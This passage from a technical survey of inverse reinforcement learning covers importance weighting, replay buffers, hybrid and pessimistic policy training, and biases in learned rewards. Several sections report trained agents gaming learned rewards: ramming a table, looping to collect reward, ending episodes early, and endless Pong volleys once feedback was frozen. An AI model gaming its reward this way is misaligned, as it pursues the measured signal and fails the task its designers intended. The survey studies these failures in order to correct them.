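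The factor $1/k$ is correct only if every source supplies the same number of samples. With 16 rounds of five rollouts and 20 demonstrations, the demonstrations are 20% of the background, but weighting the 17 sources equally would treat them as 6%. If every controller succeeds 1% of the time, this mistake alone makes the estimate of $\log Z$ about 1.0 too high. The balance heuristic avoids this error by using each source's actual share.

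Fu and colleagues observed that the reward in AIRL can lose corrections learned from an earlier policy, which makes the final reward a poor basis for training a new policy from scratch. To reduce this problem, they include rollouts from the previous 20 iterations when they train the classifier. Sestini and colleagues also replay old rollouts, and they use the reward from an earlier training iteration because the final one may have overfitted.

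AIRL's formula still contains only one policy's action probabilities, while the replayed pairs come from up to 20 policies. For the two controllers above, if the classifier trains on rollouts from both but the formula includes only the later controller, the learned return of a success relative to a failure is too high by 1.07. The error is small when recent policies are similar, which is a reason to replay only a limited number of iterations.

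Later methods keep a much larger store of past experience, the *replay buffer*, and often omit the correction. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trains AIRL's classifier on random samples from such a buffer, with the current policy in the formula and no importance weights. He tried four combinations of reward input and policy signal, and a reward that depended only on the state gave the best imitation. Fu and colleagues obtained a different ranking, so the best form of the reward probably depends on the rest of the algorithm.

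Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, criticize Discriminator-Actor-Critic, a version of GAIL with a replay buffer, for ignoring the importance weights. They acknowledge that it needs fewer rollouts in practice, but it no longer optimizes the objective that justifies it. Their alternative splits that objective into two parts. Let $\rho_\pi$, $\rho_E$ and $\rho_R$ be the state-action distributions of the policy, the expert and the replay buffer. Then

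$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\rho_R}{\rho_E}\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_R).$$

A classifier can estimate the ratio in the first term from demonstrations and buffer samples, without knowing which old policy produced each sample. The second term accounts for the difference between the buffer and the current policy. Hoshino and colleagues replace this term with an upper bound and change variables, which lets them train the policy using only starting states and buffer samples.

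On five simulated locomotion tasks with one demonstration each and two robot-arm tasks with 16, their method outperformed AIRL and another method that learns a reward. It performed about as well as Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which lacks the correction. Their implementation also departs from the derivation. It drops two terms from the reward, because earlier experiments had worked better without them, and adds a behavior cloning loss. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement over AIRL comes from the corrected objective and how much from reusing more data.

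## Using demonstrations to reduce the number of rollouts

The importance weights determine how much each rollout counts when the learner fits the reward. The learner also needs rollouts to train a policy on that reward, and it has to repeat part of this training whenever the reward changes.

The number of rollouts can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose a task has 20 choices between left and right, the expert always goes left, and the current reward is zero except at the end of one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) paths. A learner that tries one path after another needs about half a million rollouts on average to find the reward. If the next reward update moves the reward to a different path, the search starts again. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder form of this problem in simulation. As the policy slowly improved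 on the current reward, the reward learner kept finding new differences from the expert.

The demonstrations already contain a successful path, but the standard procedure uses them only to fit the reward and ignores them while training the policy. Swamy, Wu and colleagues (2023) object in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that this solves imitation, the easier problem, by repeatedly solving a harder one. Guided cost learning kept the search short by changing its controller only a little in each round. Later methods, designed for neural network policies, use the demonstrations directly when training the policy.

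### Starting rollouts from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues start rollouts from states in the demonstrations instead of always at the beginning of the task. One version works backward. For the peg, the learner starts in the expert's state at step 100 and learns the best final action. It then starts in the state at step 99, tries different torques, and finishes each attempt with what it learned for step 100. It continues this way back to step 1.

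In the example with 20 choices, suppose the reward is at the end of the expert's path. The learner has to try two actions in each of 20 states, which takes 40 short runs and 420 steps in total. Trying every path would take about 21 million steps. Doubling the number of choices doubles the runs to 80 but raises the number of paths to about a trillion.

The expert's states are enough because of an identity that Ren and colleagues also use in their proofs:

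$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi_E}\Big[\,Q^\pi_t(s_t, a_E) - Q^\pi_t(s_t, a_\pi)\Big]$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action and $a_\pi$ is the learner's. The *Q function* $Q^\pi_t(s,a)$ is the expected remaining return if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its own policy. All the states on the right-hand side come from the expert. If the learner's actions in those states are nearly as good as the expert's, given that the learner follows its own policy afterward, then it does nearly as well overall without having to explore the rest of the state space.

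However, a single bad action can lose all the remaining return, so the worst-case loss still grows with the square of the horizon, as in behavior cloning. But the learner can reduce its error rate by practicing more, while a behavior-cloned policy needs more demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues' FILTER algorithm starts each rollout from an expert state with a chosen probability and from the normal start otherwise. The normal starts let the learner practice in states that its own mistakes lead to.

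Resets require an environment that can start in any chosen state, which is usually possible in a simulator but usually not with a physical robot. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot learning a backflip, since nobody can place the robot in midair halfway through the flip. On the other hand, Ren and colleagues point out that FILTER works even if the demonstrations record only states.

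### Matching the expert instead of finding the optimum

A learned reward has to score the expert above the learner's past policies, but some untried behavior may score higher than the expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for that behavior, even though the goal is only to match the expert. Ren and colleagues prove that the learner can skip this search.

Their proof treats training as a game over $K$ rounds. In round $k$, one part of the algorithm picks a reward $f_k$ that separates the expert from the learner, and the other part picks a policy $\pi_k$. Suppose the policies are on average at most $\delta_\pi$ points behind the expert under the chosen rewards:

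$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E, f_k) - J(\pi_k, f_k)\Big] \le \delta_\pi$$

Suppose also that the learner's average shortfall under the chosen rewards is within $\delta_f$ points of its shortfall under the single candidate reward that, in hindsight, makes the shortfall largest. If the true reward is among the candidates, the shortfall under it can't exceed that maximum, so the average policy is at most $\delta_\pi + \delta_f$ points behind the expert under the true reward. With $\delta_\pi = 3$ and $\delta_f = 1$, for example, the gap is at most four points. The argument doesn't require the best policy for any reward.

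*Hybrid* reinforcement learning, which trains on both recorded data and new rollouts, can meet this weaker requirement. Ren and colleagues built two algorithms that use it. HyPE (hybrid policy emulation) collects a batch of rollouts and adds an equal number of demonstrated trajectories. It labels both with the current reward, fits a Q function to them, and shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimates. The demonstrations provide examples of high reward even if the policy has never earned high reward itself. HyPE needs no resets, and its worst-case loss is of order $T^2/\sqrt{M}$ after $M$ policy updates in each round. Keeping the loss linear in the horizon $T$ takes on the order of $T^2$ updates, or 10,000 for a 100-step task, ignoring constants. This guarantee assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that the Q functions and the dynamics meet strong conditions.

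HyPER adds a model of the dynamics, which it learns from equal shares of rollouts and demonstrations. It trains the policy inside this model, where it can reset to any expert state, and uses the real environment only to test the policy and collect data. Model errors can increase the loss by as much as $2T^2\sqrt{\epsilon_M}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon_M$ is the average KL divergence between real and predicted next states. With $T = 100$, keeping this term below 10 points requires an $\epsilon_M$ below $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$. A learned model of contact forces is unlikely to be that accurate, so the evidence for HyPER is mainly experimental.

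Ren and colleagues tested HyPE and HyPER on four walking and hopping figures in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 64 demonstrations for each figure. Because cloning can match the expert with that many demonstrations, they made the tasks harder by replacing some of the policy's actions with random ones. HyPE and HyPER approached the expert's performance faster than cloning, FILTER and an improved version of GAIL, and their lead grew as the tasks got harder. HyPER, which uses a model, ran for only 150,000 environment steps, while the methods without a model ran for a million. Ren and colleagues suspect that their algorithms beat FILTER because they use the expert's actions as well as the states.

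In a harder test, a four-legged figure had to find a goal in a large maze. FILTER and the other earlier interactive methods earned no reward. HyPE earned some but did worse than behavioral cloning. It beat cloning only when Ren and colleagues added resets in the real environment. HyPER beat cloning with resets only inside its model, and it reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. FILTER's score here is not a fair measure of resets in general, since Ren and colleagues note that its strongest earlier results on these mazes also used hybrid training.

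Less exploration can also leave more errors in the reward. In the earlier example with 1,000 trajectories, the policy rammed the table, so the learner corrected the high reward for doing so. A learner that stays close to the demonstrated insertions may never ram the table, so that reward can stay too high. This error does little harm to the current policy, and Ren and colleagues' guarantee still holds, but it matters to an engineer who later wants to train a new policy on the same reward.

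### Expert data in the replay buffer

HyPE's main idea is easy to add to existing methods. Many of them train the policy with *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that fits a Q function (the critic) and a policy (the actor) to steps from a replay buffer. In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, Wu and Choudhury (2024) modified this algorithm by filling half of each training batch with expert steps and using the expert's next action to compute the critic's targets.

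The second change addresses a problem that the first leaves open. For a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, the critic's target is $r$ plus the discounted value of $s'$. Soft actor-critic estimates that value by sampling an action from the current policy. A weak policy picks a poor action even in an expert state, so the critic underestimates the state and gives the policy little reason to return there. But a demonstration also records what the expert did next. Wu and Choudhury combine the expert's action $a'_E$ with the policy's action $a'_\pi$:

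$$V(s') = \alpha \log\left(e^{Q(s',a'_E)/\alpha} + e^{Q(s',a'_\pi)/\alpha}\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of soft actor-critic's entropy bonus, which rewards varied behavior. With $\alpha = 1$, if the critic's values are 10 for the expert's action and 4 for the policy's, the formula gives 10.002. The usual estimate would be about 4, apart from the entropy bonus. Wu and Choudhury keep the policy's action in the formula because the critic's estimate for the expert's action may be wrong. The formula also adds a small bonus of its own, giving 10.69 when both actions have a value of 10.

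They counted the training iterations each method needed to reach 70% of the expert's return, averaged over five runs:

| Task | No expert data in policy training | Expert steps in the buffer | Expert steps and expert targets | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 | 18 |
| Half-Cheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 | 2.13 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 | 3.36 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 | 2.6 |

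The speed-ups of 2.13 to 18 come from both changes together. Putting expert steps in the buffer, without the other change, gave speed-ups of 1.05 to 1.9. The 18-fold speed-up, on Hopper, is far from typical, since the combined speed-up on the other three tasks was between 2 and 3.5. Each iteration used 5,000 environment steps to train the policy and 10,000 to update the reward, so the total on Hopper fell from about 1.9 million steps to about 105,000.

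The reason for the improvement was clearer in a toy problem, a tree with seven levels in which only the leftmost path gave high reward. Both changes helped more when each node had 15 branches than when it had 10, because random exploration finds the reward less often in a wider tree. The expert targets helped most when Wu and Choudhury slowed the policy's learning so that it lagged behind the critic, and made little difference when the policy kept up. In one variant of the Walker2d experiment, however, the expert targets improved the training objective but not the real return.

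Batches with 25%, 50% and 75% expert steps did about equally well, but batches with only expert steps did worse. When all the data come from high-reward behavior, nothing lowers the critic's estimates for other actions. Those estimates are extrapolated, so the policy may choose a bad action simply because the critic was never trained on its consequences. Rollouts correct such estimates by recording what happens when the policy takes those actions.

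### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

Putting expert steps in the buffer doesn't necessarily prevent needless exploration. Wu and colleagues consider a tree in which the expert always goes left and only the leftmost path has a reward. The critic can learn from the buffer that going left is good, but the buffer has no data about going right, so an ordinary algorithm may try all the other paths before it learns that they have no reward.

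They instead use algorithms from *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains policies from a fixed data set without any new interaction. An offline learner can't test an optimistic estimate by trying the action, so many of these algorithms deliberately give low values to actions outside the data. One formal version of this pessimism picks the Q function that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s,a)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q - \mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a)^2\big].$$

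The first term lowers the value of the policy's action relative to the action $a$ in the data $\mathcal{D}$. The second keeps the Q function consistent with the recorded rewards and transitions. Here $\mathcal{T}^\pi Q$ is the reward for one step plus the value of the next state, and $\beta$ sets how strictly $Q$ must match it. In the tree, no data support going right, so the value of going right falls to the minimum and the policy goes left without exploring.

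The full method learns online. The learner runs each new policy, adds its rollouts to the buffer, and uses them to update the reward. If the policy drifts off the expert's path, the learner has data from there in the next round and can learn how to return.

Wu and colleagues tried four offline algorithms. The table shows how many iterations each needed to reach 90% of the expert's return and stay there for five iterations, averaged over three or four runs. The first row is soft actor-critic with expert steps in its buffer.

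| Policy learner | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL (conservative Q-learning) | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL (implicit Q-learning) | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

The pessimistic algorithms were faster than the baseline in 14 of the 16 comparisons, sometimes by a factor of 10 or more. But IQL and LB-SAC were slower on Half-Cheetah, and AWAC's lead on Hopper was well within the uncertainty. Only CQL was clearly faster on all four tasks. Algorithms that did well on purely offline tasks also tended to do well here, but the correlation of 0.61 explains a little over a third of the variation, so offline benchmarks are only a rough guide for choosing an algorithm.

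In a small maze, the method with CQL reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for soft actor-critic with expert steps. This is the clearest evidence that adding expert steps to the buffer may not be enough when exploration is hard. Learning from rollouts mattered more than CQL's pessimism on Half-Cheetah with occasional random actions, where the method with CQL reached 107%, soft actor-critic 100%, and cloning 78%.

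Pessimism works best when the demonstrations cover a good way to do the task. If there are few demonstrations, or they all show the same approach, a pessimistic learner may avoid a better approach just because nobody demonstrated it. A related method penalizes the policy for moving away from a cloned policy. Ren and colleagues warn that this can average two different ways of doing the task.

### Fixed rewards of 1 and 0

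*SQIL* (soft Q imitation learning; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every rollout step a reward of 0, instead of learning a reward. It trains a Q function on batches containing equal numbers of each. Actions that lead back to demonstrated states get high values because rewards of 1 are available there, which encourages the policy to correct its mistakes.

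The fixed labels still produce an average reward that changes as the policy improves. If a state-action pair occurs with frequency $\rho_E$ in the demonstrations and $\rho_R$ in the stored rollouts, its average label in the training batches is

$$\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_R(s,a)}.$$

This is the same ratio that the best possible classifier computes when it separates demonstrations from rollouts, so SQIL gets a similar training signal without a classifier. Once the rollouts resemble the demonstrations, the average label is about one half, and equal sampling keeps it from falling further. If the learner instead sampled in proportion to the available data, with 2,000 demonstrated steps and 998,000 rollout steps, good behavior would have an average label of 0.002.

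SQIL doesn't fit a reward, so the reward labels in its buffer never go out of date. When the reward is learned, the labels change after each update, and Ren and colleagues found that recomputing them for stored data improved performance.

The disadvantage is that the engineer ends up with a policy but no reward to reuse. Wu and Choudhury point out that a reward would be useful if the dynamics change or if the learner can't perform the expert's actions, as when a robot arm imitates a human hand. SQIL also labels successful rollouts 0, because the label depends only on where the data came from. This does little harm while successes are rare, but it weakens the signal once the policy is good. Ren and colleagues note that the work on SQIL doesn't rigorously analyze the effect of training the policy on data from other policies.

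### Fewer rollouts or fewer demonstrations

A method can save environment steps and still need many demonstrations. Most of the MuJoCo results for HyPE, HyPER and pessimism used about 64 demonstrations per task. Wu and colleagues used 16 when they tested expert steps in the buffer, and they got the same iteration counts as Wu and Choudhury. None of these speed-ups shows that a learner can reach the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than before.

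Ren and colleagues checked this by repeating their locomotion tests with only five demonstrations. HyPE still learned faster than the other methods that don't use a model, but HyPER did poorly. They think this is because the dynamics are hard to learn from so little data. Expert trajectories also cover a narrow range of states, so the model may be wrong just outside them. The large-maze experiments avoided this problem by drawing on a data set of 999,000 steps. Samples of 10,000 or 25,000 steps left some regions of the maze with hardly any data, so Ren and colleagues used 80,000 to train the initial model. Such data need not come from experts. They suggest that imperfect demonstrations, data from other tasks or recordings of a robot playing with objects could also improve the model.

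*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that in theory needs few demonstrations but takes too much computation to be practical. It assumes that the dynamics are known and chooses the policy whose state-action distribution is hardest to tell apart from the expert's. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, but it has to compare every pair of policies. For a million policies, it makes about 500 billion comparisons, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

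Which method is more useful depends on which resource is scarce. In a simulator, the scarce resource is usually the expert's time. On a robot, an engineer may prefer recording 50 more demonstrations to running the policy for another 100,000 steps.

### When the learner can't do what the expert did

Most guarantees for these remedies assume realizability, meaning that the learner can represent the expert's policy. This assumption often fails. For example, a person inserting a peg can feel contact that a robot without force sensors can't detect. Two robots of the same model may also differ in link length after years of wear.

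In this setting, no algorithm can be efficient on every task. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound for tasks with $T$ binary choices. If the expert's policy is outside the learner's policy class, the learner may need on the order of $2^T$ queries, even with the true reward, a simulator that can start anywhere, and an expert who will state the value of any action.

They therefore look for a condition weaker than realizability. The learner doesn't need to copy the expert's actions if it has other actions that are about as good. Let $A^\pi_r(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$ over the current policy's average behavior in state $s$ under reward $r$. Their *policy completeness error* is

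$$\epsilon_\Pi = \max_{\pi,\,r}\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\Big[\max_a A^\pi_r(s,a)\Big] - \max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi_r(s,a)\big]\right).$$

The first term is the largest improvement that any action could bring in the expert's states. The second is the largest improvement that the learner's class $\Pi$ allows. With resets to expert states and unlimited demonstrations, the average policy $\bar\pi$ after $K$ reward updates satisfies

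$$J(\pi_E) - J(\bar\pi) \le T\epsilon_\Pi + T^2\epsilon + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{K}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error of the policy search and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of candidate rewards. More practice reduces the second term, and more reward updates reduce the third. The first remains. For 100 steps and an $\epsilon_\Pi$ of 0.05, it allows a permanent loss of up to five points.

This term grows linearly with the horizon only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ stays small, but $\epsilon_\Pi$ can be as large as $T$ in the worst case. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure does not account for whether a policy can recover from a mistake. For example, a learner near the edge of a cliff could have a small $\epsilon_\Pi$ in the expert's states and still fall.

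Resetting to expert states can also waste practice. A humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. A robot arm may bring a peg to a hole but be unable to insert it the way a person would. The useful starting states are those visited by the best policy the learner can carry out. That policy isn't known in advance, so Espinosa-Dice and colleagues add states from other recordings, such as imperfect demonstrations by a robot with the same body as the learner.

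The value of these recordings depends on how well they cover the states that the best achievable policy visits. The measure of coverage is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often that policy visits a state to how often the state appears in the recordings. If the policy spends 10% of its time in a region that makes up 2% of the recordings, the ratio is at least five. If the policy visits a region that never appears in the recordings, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee gives no benefit.

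One test used a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route for the learner only. The learner solved the task when reset to states from the best achievable policy, but failed with resets to expert states or with ordinary starts. In an easier version, a time limit kept the learner from reaching the second half of the maze, and the same resets sped up learning. Other tests changed the learner's link lengths and joint ranges. The learner couldn't start in the expert's states because its body didn't fit them, but resets to states from a policy with the right body still beat ordinary starts.

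These main experiments took the additional states from an optimal policy for the learner's own body. Engineers rarely have such a policy and would have little need for imitation if they did. The results are therefore better evidence of which states are valuable than of how much ordinary robot recordings would help. The main comparisons include a clone trained on the expert and additional data together, which did poorly, but no clone trained on the additional data alone.

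The other remedies also have problems when the expert and learner differ. Wu and Choudhury argue that expert steps in the buffer can still help, because the policy can use the parts of a demonstration it can perform. This is plausible if the only difference is the learner's limited policy class. If the bodies differ, the recorded transitions show what happened to another robot, and the critic learns consequences that the learner's actions won't have. Ren and colleagues leave open whether hybrid training avoids compounding errors when the learner can't represent the expert's policy. Wu and colleagues have a similar doubt about pessimism, because the learner may need a different route to the same goal, and a pessimistic learner avoids routes that aren't in the data.

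## Checking the learned reward for remaining bias

A learned reward can still be wrong even when the background samples are a good mixture and their weights are correct. These errors are easy to miss because engineers usually judge a reward by the policy trained alongside it. That policy works in only one environment, and the learner kept changing the reward to correct the policy's latest mistakes. A reward that trains one good policy this way may not train a second one.

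### Rewards that only work near the final policy

Fu and colleagues observed with AIRL that a reward can lose corrections learned from earlier policies. Once the policy stops waving the arm about, few rollouts show that behavior, and later updates can raise the reward for it again without affecting the fit. The final reward may then distinguish a clean insertion from a slightly crooked one but give no useful guidance to an arm that starts with random torques.

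To check a learned reward for remaining bias, the engineer freezes it, trains a new policy on it from scratch and measures how often that policy succeeds at the actual task. A gap between the original policy and the new one indicates bias, as in the almond-pouring task, where new policies trained on the learned cost succeeded only 34% of the time. Sestini and colleagues evaluate all their rewards this way. They can compute exact scores for the new policies because their experts are policies trained on a known reward. On a robot, the engineer has to count successes instead.

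If a policy trained from scratch under the frozen reward never performs well, a second run that starts from a clone of the expert helps explain why. If the clone keeps performing well, the reward is probably right near the demonstrations and uninformative elsewhere. If it gets worse, the reward is wrong even near the demonstrations.

The new policy should also be tested on new instances of the task. In Sestini and colleagues' maze game, a reward learned from 30 fixed levels trained a policy that did well on those levels but not on others, so they needed 40. They know of no way to predict the required number.

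The main fix is to keep old rollouts in the classifier's training data. Sestini and colleagues also run three to five rounds of policy training between reward updates, so each update uses more varied rollouts.

### Rewards that depend on the training environment

A reward can pass this test and still fail when the environment changes. The usual cause is *reward shaping*, which adds a bonus for moving to a better state. Let the *potential* $\Phi(s)$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. The shaped reward is

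$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For the peg, the potential could be minus the distance to the hole in centimetres. With $\gamma = 1$, each centimetre toward the hole then adds one point to the reward and each centimetre away subtracts one. A round trip adds nothing, and every trajectory that starts 10 cm away and ends in the hole gets the same 10 points. As long as all episodes end at the same potential, this bonus can't change which policy is best. Fu and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that no other kind of change to a reward preserves the best policy under all possible dynamics. Demonstrations from an optimal expert therefore fit a shaped reward just as well as the original one.

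A reward that takes only the state and action as inputs can fail when the environment changes, because the bonus depends on where each action used to lead. Suppose each step in a maze has a reward of −1, and from a junction the left route to the goal takes four steps and the right route six. Turning left has an advantage of 0 and turning right an advantage of −2. A reward equal to the advantage trains a perfect policy in this maze. If a new wall then blocks the left route, turning right still has a reward of −2, but pushing left against the wall has a reward of 0, so the best policy under the old reward pushes against the wall forever.

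AIRL's basic classifier learns exactly this kind of reward. Fu and colleagues therefore split its function into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

The engineer keeps $g$ as the reward and discards $h$, which absorbs the shaping. In the maze, $g$ is −1 per step and $h$ is minus the distance to the goal. At the junction, $f$ is $-1 - 3 + 4 = 0$ for a left turn and $-1 - 5 + 4 = -2$ for a right turn. So $f$ still equals the advantage, but $g$ no longer depends on the old route. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state.

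The proof also requires the dynamics to connect all the states through chains of links, where two states are *linked* if some state can lead to either of them in one step. This condition fails in a world with two states where every action moves the agent to the other state. Adding a point to one state's reward and subtracting a point from the other's changes no behavior there, but it would change behavior in a world where the agent could stay in the same state.

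Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In a small random environment with 16 states, a learned reward that depended only on the state matched the true reward, and a policy trained on it after the dynamics changed was optimal. A policy trained on a reward that also depended on the action did little better than random behavior under the new dynamics. In a maze whose wall was in a different place in the second environment, the new policy reached the goal consistently only when trained on the state-only AIRL reward.

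In the hardest test, they disabled and shrank two of the simulated ant's four legs after learning the reward:

| What the ant with two disabled legs used | Score |
|---|---|
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from the trajectory classifier | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from the trajectory classifier | −44.8 |
| GAIL's original policy, without retraining | −58.8 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

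With the AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. But its score of 130.3 is only 41% of the score with the true reward, so much of the available performance was lost in transfer. In the rows with negative scores, the ant didn't move forward at all. The trajectory classifier is a weak comparison because it had already done badly on the undamaged ant. Its two nearly equal scores suggest that removing the action from the inputs doesn't help a reward that was already poor.

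Later users of AIRL have reported poor transfer. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the variance of the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than to AIRL itself. They recommend an on-policy algorithm for learning the reward and an off-policy one for training the new policy. The advice is plausible, but their theory is less convincing. They replace the linking condition with one on the rank of the transition matrix and show that large random matrices almost always meet it. The two-state world above also meets it, yet its reward is ambiguous, so the condition can't be sufficient as stated. Their basic random model also lets the agent jump from any state to any other in one step, which a robot arm can't do.

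A state-only reward can't represent some objectives, such as a penalty on large torques, and using one roughly halved AIRL's score on Half-Cheetah in the original environment. It is most useful when the engineer expects the environment to change and knows that the goal depends on states alone.

### Rewards that favor long or short episodes

Recovering a reward up to an additive constant is enough only when every episode has the same length. Suppose an agent in a maze loses one point per step, so it does best by reaching the goal quickly. If two points are added to every step, the agent gains one point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

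In adversarial methods, this mistake can come from the formula that turns the classifier's output $D$ into a reward. One common choice, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the consequence with three states. These could be a peg above the table, at the rim and in the hole. The expert lowers the peg and inserts it, while the learner lowers it, lifts it and lowers it again before inserting it.

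Lowering makes up half of both the expert's and the learner's steps, so the best classifier gives it $D = 1/2$. Insertion makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, so it gets $D = 2/3$. Lifting never occurs in the demonstrations, so it gets $D = 0$. The rewards, in natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's two steps earn 1.78 and the learner's four steps earn 2.44. The learner therefore earns more by adding the wasted lifting step, even though the classifier correctly identifies it.

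An agent can earn even more reward by never finishing the task. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, assume that every expert action earns the same reward and every other action earns nothing. If the discount factor is above 0.618, an agent that alternates between the two forever then earns more than one that finishes. At 0.99, the endless loop earns about 50 times as much as the final step it replaces.

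The other common choice, $\log D$, is never positive and has the opposite effect. Suppose that dropping the peg ends the attempt. An expert-like attempt of 60 steps with $D = 1/2$ earns a total reward of about −42, while five clumsy steps with $D = 0.01$ earn about −23, so the learner gets more reward by dropping the peg right away.

Both biases arise because the algorithm implicitly assigns zero reward to everything after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues instead add an *absorbing state*, which the system enters at the end and never leaves. They include it in the demonstrations and the rollouts, and the classifier learns a reward $r(s_a)$ for it. The return from the final step is then that step's reward plus the discounted sum of $r(s_a)$ over all later steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, that sum is 99 times $r(s_a)$. If the expert finishes and the learner keeps looping, the absorbing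 state is more common in the demonstrations, so its reward rises until finishing gives a higher return than looping. Kostrikov and colleagues found training much less stable when they computed the sum directly than when the critic learned it. Arnob computed it directly to improve stability, so the better choice may depend on the rest of the algorithm.

Their experiments show how much the reward's sign alone can affect learning. They trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, using an untrained classifier that always output one half. The policy reached about a third of the expert's return and beat behavior cloning without using any demonstrations. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, the same positive reward formula failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With the absorbing state, the arm learned to imitate the demonstrations.

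Discriminator-Actor-Critic also needed about 10 times fewer environment steps on average than earlier adversarial methods. This reduction comes from reusing old rollouts in a replay buffer, not from correcting the bias. GAIL could need up to 25 million steps on the MuJoCo tasks, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic beat it on all the tasks tested within a limit of one million.

The absorbing state doesn't help when an episode can end in several ways. If dropping the peg and inserting it lead to the same absorbing state, they earn the same large final reward. Jena and colleagues tested this on five small grid worlds. In the first two, episodes end only in success. In the other three, the agent can also end the episode by opening the wrong door or touching lava. The table shows success rates over three training runs.

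| Reward | Empty room | Door and key | Four doors | Red then blue door | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\log D$ | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant $\log 0.5$, no learning | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

In the empty room, a constant penalty solves the task because the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. With four doors, an agent trained with the absorbing state does no better than one that chooses a door at random. Jena and colleagues wrote their own on-policy version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic, so its scores may be lower than the original method's.

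They recommend the formula in the last row because it can be positive or negative. Their argument assumes a perfect classifier that gives equal and opposite rewards to expert and other actions. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training the classifier correctly identifies almost all rollouts, so most rewards under this formula are negative and the agent again learns to end episodes early. Sestini and colleagues avoid the problem by repeating the last step until every episode reaches a fixed length. Another option is to give each kind of ending its own absorbing state, which lets the classifier distinguish success from failure.

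### Rewards that stop changing too soon

Reward updates correct errors that a policy exploits. For example, the policy rammed the peg into the table because the learned reward was too high there. If the engineer freezes the reward, any later errors like this will remain uncorrected.

The early evidence comes from rewards based on human preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from an agent's rollouts and asked which was better. Their reward model gives the first clip a probability of

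$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp R(\sigma^1)}{\exp R(\sigma^1) + \exp R(\sigma^2)}.$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two trajectories, so the partition function has two terms and needs no sampling. Coverage still matters because the comparisons give no direct information about behavior missing from the clips.

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they instead collected them all at the beginning, the agent learned to exploit the reward's weaknesses. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and the volleys went on endlessly.

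In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added demonstrations to this method and tested it on nine games. They first trained the policy to imitate the demonstrations, then collected up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before the main training. In some runs, they also paired clips from early rollouts with demonstration clips and automatically labeled the demonstration as better. They found that the policy persistently exploited the reward only when they froze the feedback. Most of their runs used a simulated annotator with access to the game score, so they could detect when the learned reward diverged from the score.

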